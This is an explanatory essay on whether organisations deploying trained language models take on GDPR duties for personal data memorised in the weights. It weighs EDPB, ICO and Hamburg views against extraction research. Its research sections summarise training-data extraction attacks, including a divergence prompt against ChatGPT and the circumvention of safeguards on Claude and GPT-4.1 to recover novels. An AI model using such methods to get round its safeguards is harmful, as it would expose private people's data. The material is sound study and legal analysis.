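# Do deployers of trained AI models take on data protection duties for personal data in the weights?

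## How personal data could reach a deployer inside a model

Data protection law governs how organisations handle information about living people. The main statute in the EU is the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, and the United Kingdom has its own version. AI companies train their models on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, that is full of names, addresses and episodes from people's lives. Some of this information may stay inside the finished model. Most businesses that use a model did not train it. They rent access or download a copy, and few have seen the training text. European regulators have not settled whether such a business becomes responsible for any personal information inside the model.

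The developer of a model is the organisation that trained it. A deployer is an organisation whose own service uses a model that someone else trained.

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model on scraped web pages, 40 of which give the home address of Anna, a woman with a rare name. The developer releases the model as open-weight, so anyone may download and run it. A small firm downloads the 8-billion-parameter model and uses it to draft replies to customers. Anna is not a customer, and nobody at the firm ever asks the model about her.

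### Weights and training

The firm has downloaded a file that is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Nothing in it looks like a sentence or an address. Eight billion weights, at two bytes each, take up about 16 gigabytes. A short set of instructions specifies how a computer combines the weights with an input, such as a customer's email, to produce an output.

Training sets a model's weights and requires text, much of which developers get by web scraping, the automated collection of material from public websites. Typical sources include news outlets, social media, forums and personal websites, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The EU's supervisory authorities, the public bodies that enforce data protection law, agree common positions in the EDPB. Its consultation draft, *Guidelines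 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), describes scraping as a large-scale activity that often happens without the knowledge of the people concerned.

A language model is trained roughly as follows. A program takes a passage of the collected text and cuts it into short pieces called tokens. At each point in the passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program already has the real next token, so it can calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have made that token more probable. It moves each weight a tiny step in that direction and goes on to the next passage. (In mathematical terms, it is lowering the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the real next token.) The final weights are the accumulated effect of a vast number of these steps, and the program never pastes the text into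 the file.

Most of those steps serve general patterns, such as the usual order of street, number and town, because the training text for a model of this size is far larger than 16 gigabytes and the file could not hold a copy of it. But each time one of the 40 pages came up, the program also adjusted the weights to make Anna's street and house number more likely to follow her name. If her name were common, thousands of other pages would have shifted the weights towards other addresses, but it is rare, so few pages did. Researchers have to measure whether 40 repetitions are enough to store the address itself, which they call memorisation. The EDPB's position is that personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, as mathematical objects from which someone might be able to recover it.

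### The model and the system around it

A weight file does nothing until someone builds software around it. The EDPB follows the EU's AI Act in treating a model as a component that becomes part of an AI system when a developer or deployer adds other components, such as a user interface. In the firm's case, the system consists of the model, a program that runs it, a standing instruction to be brief and polite, and the customer's email. It might also include a connection to the order database, or an output filter, which is software that blocks certain answers without changing the weights.

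Personal data can therefore enter the system in more than one way. The firm itself feeds in the customer's email, which is personal data, and the GDPR plainly applies to it. Anna's address, if it is there at all, came in with the weights, and the dispute is about data of this kind. Outputs are also imperfect evidence of what the weights contain, because some systems search the web or a document store while composing an answer. Such a system could print Anna's address even if the weights hold no trace of it. A filter can also keep the address out of the output without removing it from the weights.

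### How a model gets from developer to deployer

With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers. The deployer sends a prompt over the internet, and the provider runs the model and returns text. The deployer never possesses the weights and usually cannot inspect or alter them. The UK's supervisory authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls this arrangement "closed-access" in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation paper that sets out its "emerging thinking" and is not final guidance. The ICO observes that deployers of such models may not get the information they would need to influence the main decisions about the processing.

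The developer of an open-weight model publishes the complete weights, often through a third-party platform, and the deployer copies them to a machine it controls. Any personal data in the weights is then on the deployer's disk, where the developer can't reach it. The ICO says that such a release is irreversible and that people downstream may remove security measures. It adds that if the weights contain personal data, publishing them is itself processing that the developer has to justify. Someone who privately buys an "off-the-shelf" copy, another of the ICO's scenarios, is in much the same physical position as someone who downloads an open-weight model.

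Fine-tuning complicates both routes. It is further training that starts from the existing weights, usually on a much smaller set of texts. A firm can fine-tune a downloaded model on its own computers or ask a provider to do it. In one of the ICO's scenarios, company B sends its customer data to company A, which uses the data to fine-tune its base model and then runs the new version for B in A's cloud. A fine-tuned copy may keep much of what the base model held and may take up new personal data as well. Sometimes this is intended, as in the EDPB's example of a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of one person's voice in order to mimic it. The EDPB regards such a model as clearly not anonymous. Anna's case is harder because nobody wanted her address in the weights.

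### The legal terms

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person (the "data subject"). A person can be identified directly or indirectly, by a name, an identification number, location data or a combination of personal traits. Under Recital 26, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, whether someone is identifiable depends on which means of identification are "reasonably likely to be used", and those open to people other than the controller count too. If no one can be identified by those means, the information is anonymous and falls outside the GDPR. A model is therefore anonymous if no one can obtain from it, by means reasonably likely to be used, personal data about people in its training data.

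Processing covers almost anything an organisation can do with personal data. The list in Article 4 includes collection, retrieval, use, dissemination and erasure. It also includes storage, so an organisation that keeps personal data in a file it never opens is still processing that data.

The law then divides organisations into controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, alone or jointly with others. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf, as a payroll bureau does when it pays another company's staff. An organisation can be a controller for one operation and a processor for another. Its role depends on who has real influence over the purposes and means, and the ICO stresses that a contract does not necessarily settle this.

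Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller:

- It needs a legal basis for each processing activity. Article 6 has a closed list of six, among them consent, the performance of a contract with the data subject, and legitimate interests, which the data subject's own interests and rights may override. A firm that holds Anna's address by accident has neither her consent nor a contract with her, which leaves legitimate interests as the likely candidate. For sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, Article 9 adds a prohibition with limited exceptions.
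- It must respect principles such as accuracy, data minimisation (holding no more than the purpose requires) and limits on storage time. Under the accountability rule in Article 5(2) it must also be able to demonstrate that it does so.
- It must give effect to data subjects' rights. These include the right to information about the processing, the right to object to processing that rests on legitimate interests and, under certain conditions, the right to have data erased.

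The rules cover controllers and processors with an establishment in the EU, wherever their servers are. They also cover organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, so they apply to many foreign developers.

The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) keeps the EU's definitions of personal data, processing and processor word for word, and its definition of a controller differs only slightly. Parliament has since amended the text in other respects, most recently through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The ICO enforces the UK regulation and is not part of the EDPB, so the two bodies can come to interpret the same wording differently.

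In the EU, an EDPB opinion is influential but is not law. The Irish supervisory authority requested the 2024 opinion, pointing out that the national authorities had no harmonised position on AI models. The Board addressed its answer to those authorities, who should take "utmost account" of it when they investigate and should judge each model on its own facts. Article 64 of the GDPR uses the same phrase for an authority that has submitted a draft decision to the Board. That authority has two weeks to say whether it will keep or amend the draft. If it does not intend to follow the opinion, the matter goes to the dispute procedure in Article 65, where the Board can take a binding decision. Courts can read the GDPR differently, and the opinion does not directly bind deployers. A deployer would still be unwise to ignore it, because the national authorities read it before opening an investigation.

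In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the definition of personal data as part of a reform package, the Digital Omnibus. The member states' governments announced their negotiating position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet agreed on its position at that point.

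### The argument for deployer responsibility

The case for holding a deployer responsible runs in four steps:

1. The weights hold information relating to particular people.
2. Those people are identifiable by means reasonably likely to be used.
3. The deployer processes that information and is its controller.
4. The controller's duties therefore apply to the deployer.

Steps 1 and 2 together amount to the claim that the weights contain personal data. They match the two main questions in the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a consultation draft: whether the information relates to a natural person, and whether that person is identified or identifiable. If the answer to either is no, the information is anonymous. On the first question, the Board accepts a link through content, purpose or effect, and accepts that revealing the link may take some processing. Anna's address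 on a web page visibly relates to her by its content. The weights have no readable line containing her address, so the claim that they contain it has to mean that a suitable prompt or calculation would extract it. An experiment can test this.

If the model outputs the address next to Anna's name, she is identified. At step 2, it is uncertain whether anyone is reasonably likely to extract the address. The EDPB holds that this may vary between entities, so the answer might differ for a research laboratory with extraction tools and a firm that drafts emails.

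Step 3 claims that the firm both processes Anna's address and is a controller for it. If steps 1 and 2 hold, the firm processes the address simply by storing the file. Even this is open to argument with a hosted model, because the deployer stores nothing. It is harder to show that the firm is a controller. It chose the model and the purpose, but it never decided to do anything with Anna's address and does not know that it might have it.

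Step 4 looks automatic, since the GDPR imposes its duties on controllers as such, but those duties can be hard to perform in practice. An employee can easily honour a right to erasure in a customer database by finding the row and deleting it. A model with 8 billion weights has no such row, so a firm may have a duty that it has no obvious way to perform.

If the argument fails at step 1, the weights contain no personal data in anyone's hands, and the developer is as free to hold and publish them as the firm is to run them. A failure at step 3 would relieve only the deployer of data protection duties. Anna's address would still be personal data, and she would have to look for another controller responsible for it.

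### Three meanings of "inherit"

Asking whether a deployer "inherits" the developer's data protection problems conflates three issues that the law treats separately.

One meaning of "take on" is to inherit the developer's past liability. An authority could then fine the deploying firm for the scraping of Anna's address if the developer had no legal basis for it. The GDPR gives little support for this, because Article 5(2) makes the controller of the processing in question responsible, and the firm had no say in what the developer collected. The ICO treats developers as the controllers for the initial collection where third parties cannot in practice see the training data. The EDPB likewise tells authorities to assess the developer's processing and the deployer's separately.

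A deployer might instead acquire its own duties because of what it does with the model after obtaining it. The four-step argument is about duties in this sense. They would begin on the day of the download and would exist even if the developer had broken no rules.

A developer's earlier breach can affect a deployer that had no part in it. Supervisory authorities can order the developer to erase a model, where that is proportionate. They can also ask whether the deployer checked how the model was developed, and can count the original unlawfulness against a deployer that relies on legitimate interests. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the developer's breach should not affect the lawfulness of running it, although authorities may still take corrective measures against the developer over the original processing. If personal data is still in the weights, the outcome may depend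 largely on what the deployer could have found out before downloading the model, and it would be hard to justify overlooking a published ruling against the developer.

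## What can be extracted from a trained model

The argument for deployer responsibility starts from the premise that the weights hold information about particular people. Researchers have tested such claims for several years and have recovered names, phone numbers, postal addresses and a few almost complete novels from language models. They have also found that models retain only a small part of their training text. Most of the experiments concern books, web boilerplate, invented biographies or people with an entry in a public database. Anna is a private person whose address appears on 40 web pages, so the results apply to her case only indirectly.

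### What researchers test for

A model has memorised a passage verbatim if its weights store enough information to reproduce the passage word for word. Researchers test for this by examining the model's outputs and the probabilities it assigns.

The most common test is discoverable extraction. The tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, enters the first 50 (the prefix) and checks whether the model continues with exactly the other 50 (the suffix). To test for Anna's address, someone would need one of the 40 pages and would enter the words leading up to the address. That person would learn nothing new about Anna, but a success would show that anybody who had only the first half of the passage could obtain the second.

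Outsiders usually don't have the training text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines a passage as extractable if an adversary without access to the training set can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. In practice, the attacker generates a large amount of text and then identifies which parts are copied from the training data. This can reveal details about people the attacker had never heard of. Finding details about a chosen person is harder, and the best-known attacks did not attempt it.

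Membership inference only tests whether a given record was in the training set. It relies on models tending to give training text a higher probability than comparable new text. The tester sets a cut-off and counts everything above it as a training record. To test for a web page about Anna, the tester would already need to have the page. A positive result can be revealing if the training set is itself sensitive, such as the patient files of a cancer clinic. If the training set is a general web scrape, the result adds little to what the page already discloses.

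A model can also produce facts about a person that appeared nowhere in its training text. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites work by Staab and colleagues in which large models predicted traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. If someone pasted Anna's forum posts into the firm's model and it named her city, the output would be information about her. But it would come from the posts and general patterns of language, so a model trained on nothing about Anna could do the same.

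Of these methods, only extraction takes stored details about a named person out of the weights and gives them to someone who lacked them. The line between extraction and inference is not perfectly sharp, however. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) added chat logs under randomly assigned usernames to a training set. Each log reflected a persona that the training text did not state. When asked to pick the persona behind a username from ten candidates, the models did little better than chance. When asked to match a persona to a username, their best result was 34%, for chats that appeared 64 times. So a model can sometimes connect a particular user with a trait that the training text only implied.

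### How many attempts extraction takes

The same prompt can produce different answers because the software normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The standard version of discoverable extraction removes this randomness by always taking the most probable token, a procedure called greedy decoding, and records a single success or failure. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes et al., 2024) argues that greedy decoding can understate what users can extract, and proposes measuring the probability of extraction instead.

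The probability *q* that one query returns the exact target is the product of the probabilities of the target's tokens, each given the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as tokens are added. Fifty tokens at 90% each give a *q* of about 0.5%, and ten tokens at 50% each give about 0.1%.

One query misses with probability 1 − *q*. If the queries are independent, all *n* of them miss with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is

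1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each query has probability *q* of producing a piece of personal data, an attacker needs at least log(1 − *P*) / log(1 − *q*) queries to extract it with probability *P*. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives this formula. Suppose a prompt containing Anna's name has a 0.001 chance of producing her address. An attacker would then need 693 queries for a 50% chance of seeing the address and 2,995 for a 95% chance. A short script could send that many prompts to a downloaded model.

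Whoever runs the script still has to recognise the true address, which would appear about three times on average among 2,995 outputs. If several wrong addresses also appear three times, a stranger cannot tell which is Anna's. The attack works if the true address appears more often than any other, or if a second source confirms it.

A tester who has the weights and a candidate address can calculate *q* without sampling. One run of the model over the text gives the probability of each token, and the tester calculates *q* from those probabilities. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used this method on passages throughout 200 books.

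### Memory or a good guess

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue that when a model generates a passage from its training data, this does not necessarily prove that it memorised the passage. A model may produce a correct sentence without having stored it. They give the example of a model that adds two numbers correctly although the sum was never in its training text.

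In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) accept that a match alone is weak evidence of memorisation, but they think a comparison can strengthen it. The tester runs the same procedure on similar text that the model cannot have seen. The success rate on that text is the rate of good guessing, and only results above it count as evidence of memorisation.

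An extraction test on OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus, used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of training and 5,000 from after it. When the model had to supply ten tokens, it reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. The later passages, which served as a comparison, gave a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so guessing could account for about 24% of the apparent extraction. When the model had to supply 50 tokens, it reproduced only 0.74% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate fell to 0.04%. That rate came from a single match, in a passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

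An address is closer to ten tokens than to fifty, so a single correct output is weaker evidence of memorisation than a reproduced page of a novel. A given value of *q* is also easier to reach over a short text. A *q* of 0.001 requires an average probability of about 87% per token over 50 tokens, which unfamiliar text seldom reaches, but only about 50% over ten. However, the 24% figure comes from encyclopaedia prose, and a house number is surely harder to guess than the end of a sentence about a football season. A fair comparison for Anna would use the addresses of people who were absent from the training set. If the model almost never produced those correctly, producing hers would be strong evidence that it had memorised her address.

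The comparison can also reveal memorised text that nobody could realistically extract. In a 2026 study, Cooper and colleagues examined *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using a later book by the same author as the control. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but an attacker allowed 100,000 queries per passage could expect to obtain only 12.3% of it word for word. Some of the remaining passages had such low probabilities that extraction would be impractical. A passage with a *q* of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ queries, which at a thousand per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison and can also be obtained within a realistic number of queries. The difference matters for a legal test that depends on which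 means are reasonably likely to be used.

### Personal details from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

The first well-known attack on a large language model targeted GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. They ranked the samples by signs of memorisation, such as GPT-2 assigning a text a much higher probability than a smaller model did. They examined 1,800 of the highest-ranked samples, and OpenAI checked these against the training data.

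Of the 1,800 candidates, 604 were memorised. Excluding news stories, 46 contained the names of individuals. Another 32 contained contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. One output gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Another contained the usernames of six people in a chat that appeared in only one training document. Because the team had picked out the most suspicious samples, 604 in 1,800 is not the rate at which GPT-2 leaked text in general. The 604 make up 0.1% of all 600,000 samples, which the team considers an extremely loose lower bound because it inspected so few.

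Some of the memorised content had since disappeared from the web pages it came from. Other outputs joined unrelated memorised fragments, which can produce false statements about real people. In one, GPT-2 described the real murder of a woman in 2013 but named a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting as the murderer.

ChatGPT was harder to attack because OpenAI had trained it to act as an assistant and decline some requests. Nasr and colleagues first tried an attack that had worked on other models. Only 0.02% of the tokens in the output were part of a copied passage of 50 tokens or more, so the model looked safe. They then found an unusual instruction that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and produce text resembling its training data. For about $200 in fees, they collected more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages and verified them against nine terabytes of web text.

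They also searched 15,000 of the outputs for personal details such as phone numbers, email addresses, postal addresses and birthdays. Of the outputs they tested, 16.9% contained details that matched the web text. Where an output appeared to contain personal details, those details were real in 85.8% of cases. These percentages cover only outputs produced by the attack, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user would have seen someone's phone number. The attack was specific to that model, and the researchers told OpenAI about it three months before publishing.

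### Tests on named people

Staufer tested whether models had memorised facts about particular people, whereas the attacks on GPT-2 and ChatGPT collected whatever text the models produced. He selected 200 people from Wikidata, a public database of facts, half with a strong presence on the web and half with a weak one. For each person he tested five facts (occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship) on 15 models with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters. He phrased each fact eleven ways and compared the probability of the true value with those of 100 false ones. He corrected the scores for how probable each value was under the model regardless of the person, and for guesses based on how a name sounds. He counted a fact as memorised if the true value scored highest.

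For Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the size the firm downloaded, the average memorisation rate was 38.8% for the well-known group and 22.4% for the others. These rates count only facts the model got right consistently across phrasings. If success in any one phrasing is enough, the rate for the well-known group rises above 80% for all five facts. The model had memorised at least one fact about 97 of the 100 lesser-known people. Results varied considerably by developer, and a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral had memorised at least one fact about 54 of them.

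This experiment is the closest to the legal problem because it tests what a model holds about a given individual. It has two weaknesses as evidence about Anna. First, ranking the right birthplace above 100 wrong ones is much easier than writing it out unprompted. Second, even the lesser-known people in the sample have a Wikidata entry, and Anna presumably does not.

Researchers who test models on facts about real people rarely know how often each fact appeared in the training text. Wei and colleagues therefore inserted invented biographies into the training sets of their own models, which had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. Each biography listed details such as a birthplace, a university, a birthday and an email address, and the team randomly chose how many times it would appear, from 0 to 256. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 appearances were enough for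 the model to fill in a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt supplied the other facts in the biography. Accuracy was considerably lower when the prompt gave only a name.

In Staufer's experiments, by contrast, extra facts lowered the memorisation rate. This may be because the *Hubble* prompts repeated the training text, so the model only had to continue a sequence from its training data. Staufer's added facts came from a database and may not have appeared next to each other in the training data. If this explanation is right, someone who knows the wording of one of the 40 pages is more likely to extract Anna's address than someone who only knows more facts about her.

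Anna's address probably appears in slightly different wording from page to page. Wei and colleagues tested this by training models on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies, and the models could still supply the details. At high repetition, prompts with only a name worked better on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases than on the one trained on copies. Varied wording apparently links a fact more firmly to a person than to one string of words, so it does not protect Anna. The team also found that a model may retain one detail from a document and lose another, so showing that it recalls her employer would not show that it recalls her address.

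### Why a model keeps some passages

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that a model reproduces more of its training text when the model is larger, when a passage occurs more often in the training data, and when the prompt is longer. Each relationship is roughly log-linear, meaning that every tenfold increase in model size, repetition or prompt length adds about the same amount of memorisation. The pattern is less regular across different model families.

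Repetition matters because each time a passage occurs in training, the weights change to make the model slightly more likely to produce it. The GPT-2 team observed this effect in a single document that contained many web addresses, each repeated a different number of times. The largest GPT-2 produced every address they tested that occurred at least 33 times, and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. This result does not show that Anna's 40 pages are enough for a model to reproduce her data, because OpenAI went through the training data about 12 times, so 33 occurrences amounted to roughly 400 exposures, and the training set was tiny by present standards.

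The size of the training set matters because other text dilutes a repeated passage. When Wei and colleagues increased the training set from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens and kept the biographies the same, memorisation weakened at nearly every level of repetition. They conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the training set. Developers now train models of this size on far more tokens, up to 15 trillion in the case of Llama 3. On a simple proportional rule, 40 appearances in 15 trillion tokens correspond to about a quarter of one appearance in 100 billion, which would make it unlikely that the firm's model could reproduce Anna's address. However, the rule is a long extrapolation from two training sets. It also assumes that the developer trained on each page once, and developers may train on some sources repeatedly.

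What remains in a model also depends on when the text appeared in training. In the *Hubble* experiments, biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training were gone from the finished model, while those that appeared only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than usual. A deployer normally cannot know when a page appeared in training.

Larger models memorise more from the same text. The smallest GPT-2, which has about a twelfth as many parameters as the largest, produced none of the repeated web addresses in the main test. The 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* models needed fewer repetitions to memorise a text than the 1-billion-parameter models. Size is not the only factor, though. In Staufer's lesser-known group, Llama 3.1 70B had a lower memorisation rate than the 8B version (18.7% against 22.4%).

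The same model can reveal more or less of what is stored in its weights depending on the prompt. GPT-2 gave the first 25 digits of pi correctly when prompted with only the opening digits, and 799 when the prompt also said that the number was pi. A test with a poorly chosen prompt can therefore miss most of what a model has stored.

### How much a model can hold

Morris and colleagues estimated how much a model can memorise by training small models on random sequences of tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting it must come from memorisation. The amount stored rose with the size of the training set and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter at double the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. The models had at most 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model with 8 billion assumes that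 capacity per parameter stays about the same at that size.

On that assumption, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Divided evenly among 15 trillion tokens of training text, that is about 0.002 bits per token. If Anna's address takes up ten tokens on each of the 40 pages, its share would be 400 × 0.002 bits, which is less than one bit. By comparison, 40 bits can distinguish a trillion possibilities, more than enough to specify any address on earth. The address's small share gives some support to the view that weights contain only statistical patterns.

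But training does not divide capacity evenly. Most passages leave almost nothing of their own in the model, because general patterns already predict them well enough or because nothing reinforces their peculiarities. This leaves capacity for the exceptions. At 40 bits each, 28.8 billion bits would hold 720 million addresses if the model stored nothing else. A model can therefore recall some addresses, or an entire novel, in full even if the average is close to zero. The average limits how much a model can memorise in total, but it cannot be used to tell whose data the model has memorised.

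Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. As the training set grew, the models came to reproduce training passages no more often than unseen ones, and the researchers attribute all remaining matches to generalisation. This is good evidence that a large model seldom memorises a passage that appears only once in its training data. This evidence does not cover information that recurs across many different pages, as Anna's address does. Removing duplicate documents would leave most of those pages in place.

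The same experiments help explain why membership inference often fails on large models. Morris and colleagues scored the attack on a scale where 0.5 means guessing. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 19 million passages, they predicted a score of 0.95 and measured 0.96. With 171 million passages, they predicted and measured 0.55. Their formula puts the score at 0.5 once a developer uses 100 or more training tokens per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens is well past that point, at 1,875 tokens per parameter. The prediction applies to the average record and a simple form of the attack. Wei and colleagues found that membership inference on the largest *Hubble* model became easier as the number of copies of a record in the training data rose. A failed test on randomly chosen records would therefore be poor evidence about a person whose details occur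 many times in the data.

### Whole books and ordinary prompts

Copyright lawsuits have prompted much of the recent research, so many of the results concern novels. Cooper and colleagues (2025) studied 200 books and 14 open-weight models and found that most models had not memorised most books, in whole or in part. Llama 3.1 70B, however, had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. The team generated a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel from its first few words.

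Those models had no safeguards. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four hosted models, run in August and September 2025. The developers have since superseded all four. In single runs, the researchers recovered 95.8% of the same novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to get round the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, while the other two complied with a direct request. Most of their experiments, on eleven books still in copyright, yielded 10% or less. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the percentages can't be used to rank the developers. The results do show that a model can hold a long text that its safeguards normally keep from users.

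Memorisation of a famous novel is imperfect evidence that a model would memorise a private address. Training sets may contain many copies of the novel and quotations from it, and few private individuals get that much coverage. The usual threshold of 50 matching tokens suits prose but would miss an address. The same mechanism applies to both, however. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books into training data equally often, their models memorised both to a similar degree. Repetition therefore seems to matter more than fame, so a model could also memorise a private person's details if they appear on enough pages.

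All of these experimenters were trying to extract training text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measures how much training text models output when nobody is trying to extract it. The study used three models with public training data and checked every output against all of that data. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text.

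| What the model received | Outputs with a long copied passage |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentences resembling the training material | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt at all | 1.9–41.4% |

The high figures for generation without a prompt came largely from licences, computer code and templates that appear repeatedly on the web. A firm that drafts replies to customers always supplies a prompt, and its emails look more like the everyday sentences in the first row, so the firm is unlikely ever to see a long copied passage about a stranger, let alone Anna's address. The comparison is loose, because Barmina and colleagues did not use real customer queries or count personal details. They also tested only base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant, and they warn against applying the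 results to models that have.

### What developers' own tests can miss

Developers sometimes publish memorisation tests when they release a model, and a deployer may have little other evidence of what the model has memorised. These tests typically use discoverable extraction with greedy decoding. They can miss a passage that would appear once in a few hundred ordinary attempts, a problem Hayes and colleagues raised. Anna's address, with a *q* of 0.001, could easily fail to appear in a single greedy test but still be extracted by someone who prompted the model repeatedly.

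Training a model to act as an assistant can also hide what it has memorised. Nasr and colleagues ran the standard prefix test on 1,000 long passages they had already extracted from ChatGPT. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% correctly, although it had memorised them all. A closely related OpenAI model with less conversational training completed 75%. A developer who tested only the finished chatbot would have concluded that it had memorised very little.

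Even on a model without such training, different methods find different passages. Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, with both the prefix test and an attack that used no training text. The attack recovered about 35% of the passages the prefix test had identified. It also found passages the prefix test had missed, which raised the known total by roughly 11%.

Published tests usually report an average over randomly chosen passages, and a random sample from trillions of tokens is very unlikely to include any of the 40 pages about Anna. The developer would have to test the model for her address specifically, using several prompts and suitable addresses for comparison. A positive result could be convincing, but a negative one would be less so because the weights may still encode a text that a particular prompt and procedure fail to bring out, as Cooper and colleagues point out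 in their 2026 paper.

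## Whether weights contain personal data

Language models can output real people's contact details from their training text, but authorities disagree about what this means in law. Hamburg's data protection authority holds that a language model stores no personal data, so a deployer can keep a copy without taking on duties for its contents. The deployer would have duties only for personal data in its prompts or outputs. The European Data Protection Board holds that some models trained on personal data still contain it and others do not, so authorities have to examine each one. On this view, a deployer's duties depend on what personal data someone could get out of the model.

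### Hamburg's argument

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, is a non-binding discussion paper that offers guidance to companies and public bodies. Bloomberg Law called its conclusion controversial six weeks after it appeared, in *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024).

The argument starts with tokens, which are usually smaller than words. The Commissioner's example is the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"). A typical program splits it into "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. The model has no entry for the full name, and none of these pieces is specific to Mia Müller. For example, "ogen" also ends "personenbezogen" ("personal", as in "personal data"), and "gel" can begin "gelb" ("yellow").

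According to the Commissioner, the model holds relations between tokens. Training represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the positions of these embeddings reflect how tokens occur together. After "Mü", the token "ller" is more likely in many contexts than "he", which would form "Mühe", the German word for "effort". The Commissioner regards this as knowledge about the German language, with no information about any particular Mia Müller. In the Commissioner's view, personal details in the training text lose their concrete features and their links to individuals during training, and the model then creates each output anew instead of returning a stored record as a database does.

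The Commissioner next turns to the legal requirement that personal data relate to a person, and takes the meaning of "relates" from decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). These decisions covered internet addresses, exam answers, vehicle identification numbers and codes that record a web user's advertising choices. The Commissioner argues that in each case the information served to point to a specific person or to something belonging to that person, and that tokens and embeddings lack this "direct, targeted association". If so, the argument for deployer responsibility fails at its first step, whether or not anybody has the means to identify Anna.

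The Commissioner also has a fallback argument. It accepts that attackers have made fine-tuned models reproduce training data, but it doubts that this proves storage in the legal sense, because a model may match its training text by coincidence. An attack also takes expertise and time, and the attacker needs the original training data to distinguish real details from invented ones. The CJEU counts only means of identification that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort, and the Commissioner thinks extraction attacks may be unlawful and take too much effort.

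### What would follow for Anna and the firm

If the Commissioner is right, storing a language model is not processing personal data. The firm would need no legal basis to keep the file on its server. Anna could not demand that the firm correct or erase anything in the weights, and the GDPR's accuracy principle would not apply to the model itself.

The Commissioner imagines a person who types her name into a company's chatbot and gets false information about herself. She would still have rights over the system's inputs and outputs. She can ask the company to give her access to the data in that exchange, to correct it and, where the conditions apply, to erase it.

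A developer's unlawful training would not make it unlawful for the firm to use the model. The Commissioner attributes the violation only to the developer. However, a firm that fine-tunes a model on personal data needs its own legal basis for that training. The Commissioner advises it to use as little personal data as possible and to prefer synthetic data where it would be sufficient.

Even on this view, a firm that runs a model locally should adopt the developer's safeguards against extraction and add its own, such as filters. A firm that uses a hosted model should choose a provider with such safeguards and agree with it on who is responsible for what before the service starts. This advice is in tension with the claim that the weights contain no personal data to extract. The Commissioner would presumably reply that an output can be personal data even if the weights are not. A footnote in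 the paper expresses doubt that even extractable records are personal data.

Safeguards on a model's output protect people only if someone responsible controls that output. The firm can filter its own replies, but anyone else can download the same model and run it without a filter. If weights never contain personal data, a developer that publishes a model from which strangers can extract Anna's address has not disclosed her address. After training, the first person to process it would be the stranger who extracts it. The theft of an internal model fine-tuned on patient records would also not in itself be a breach of the patients' data, even if the thief could easily recover the records.

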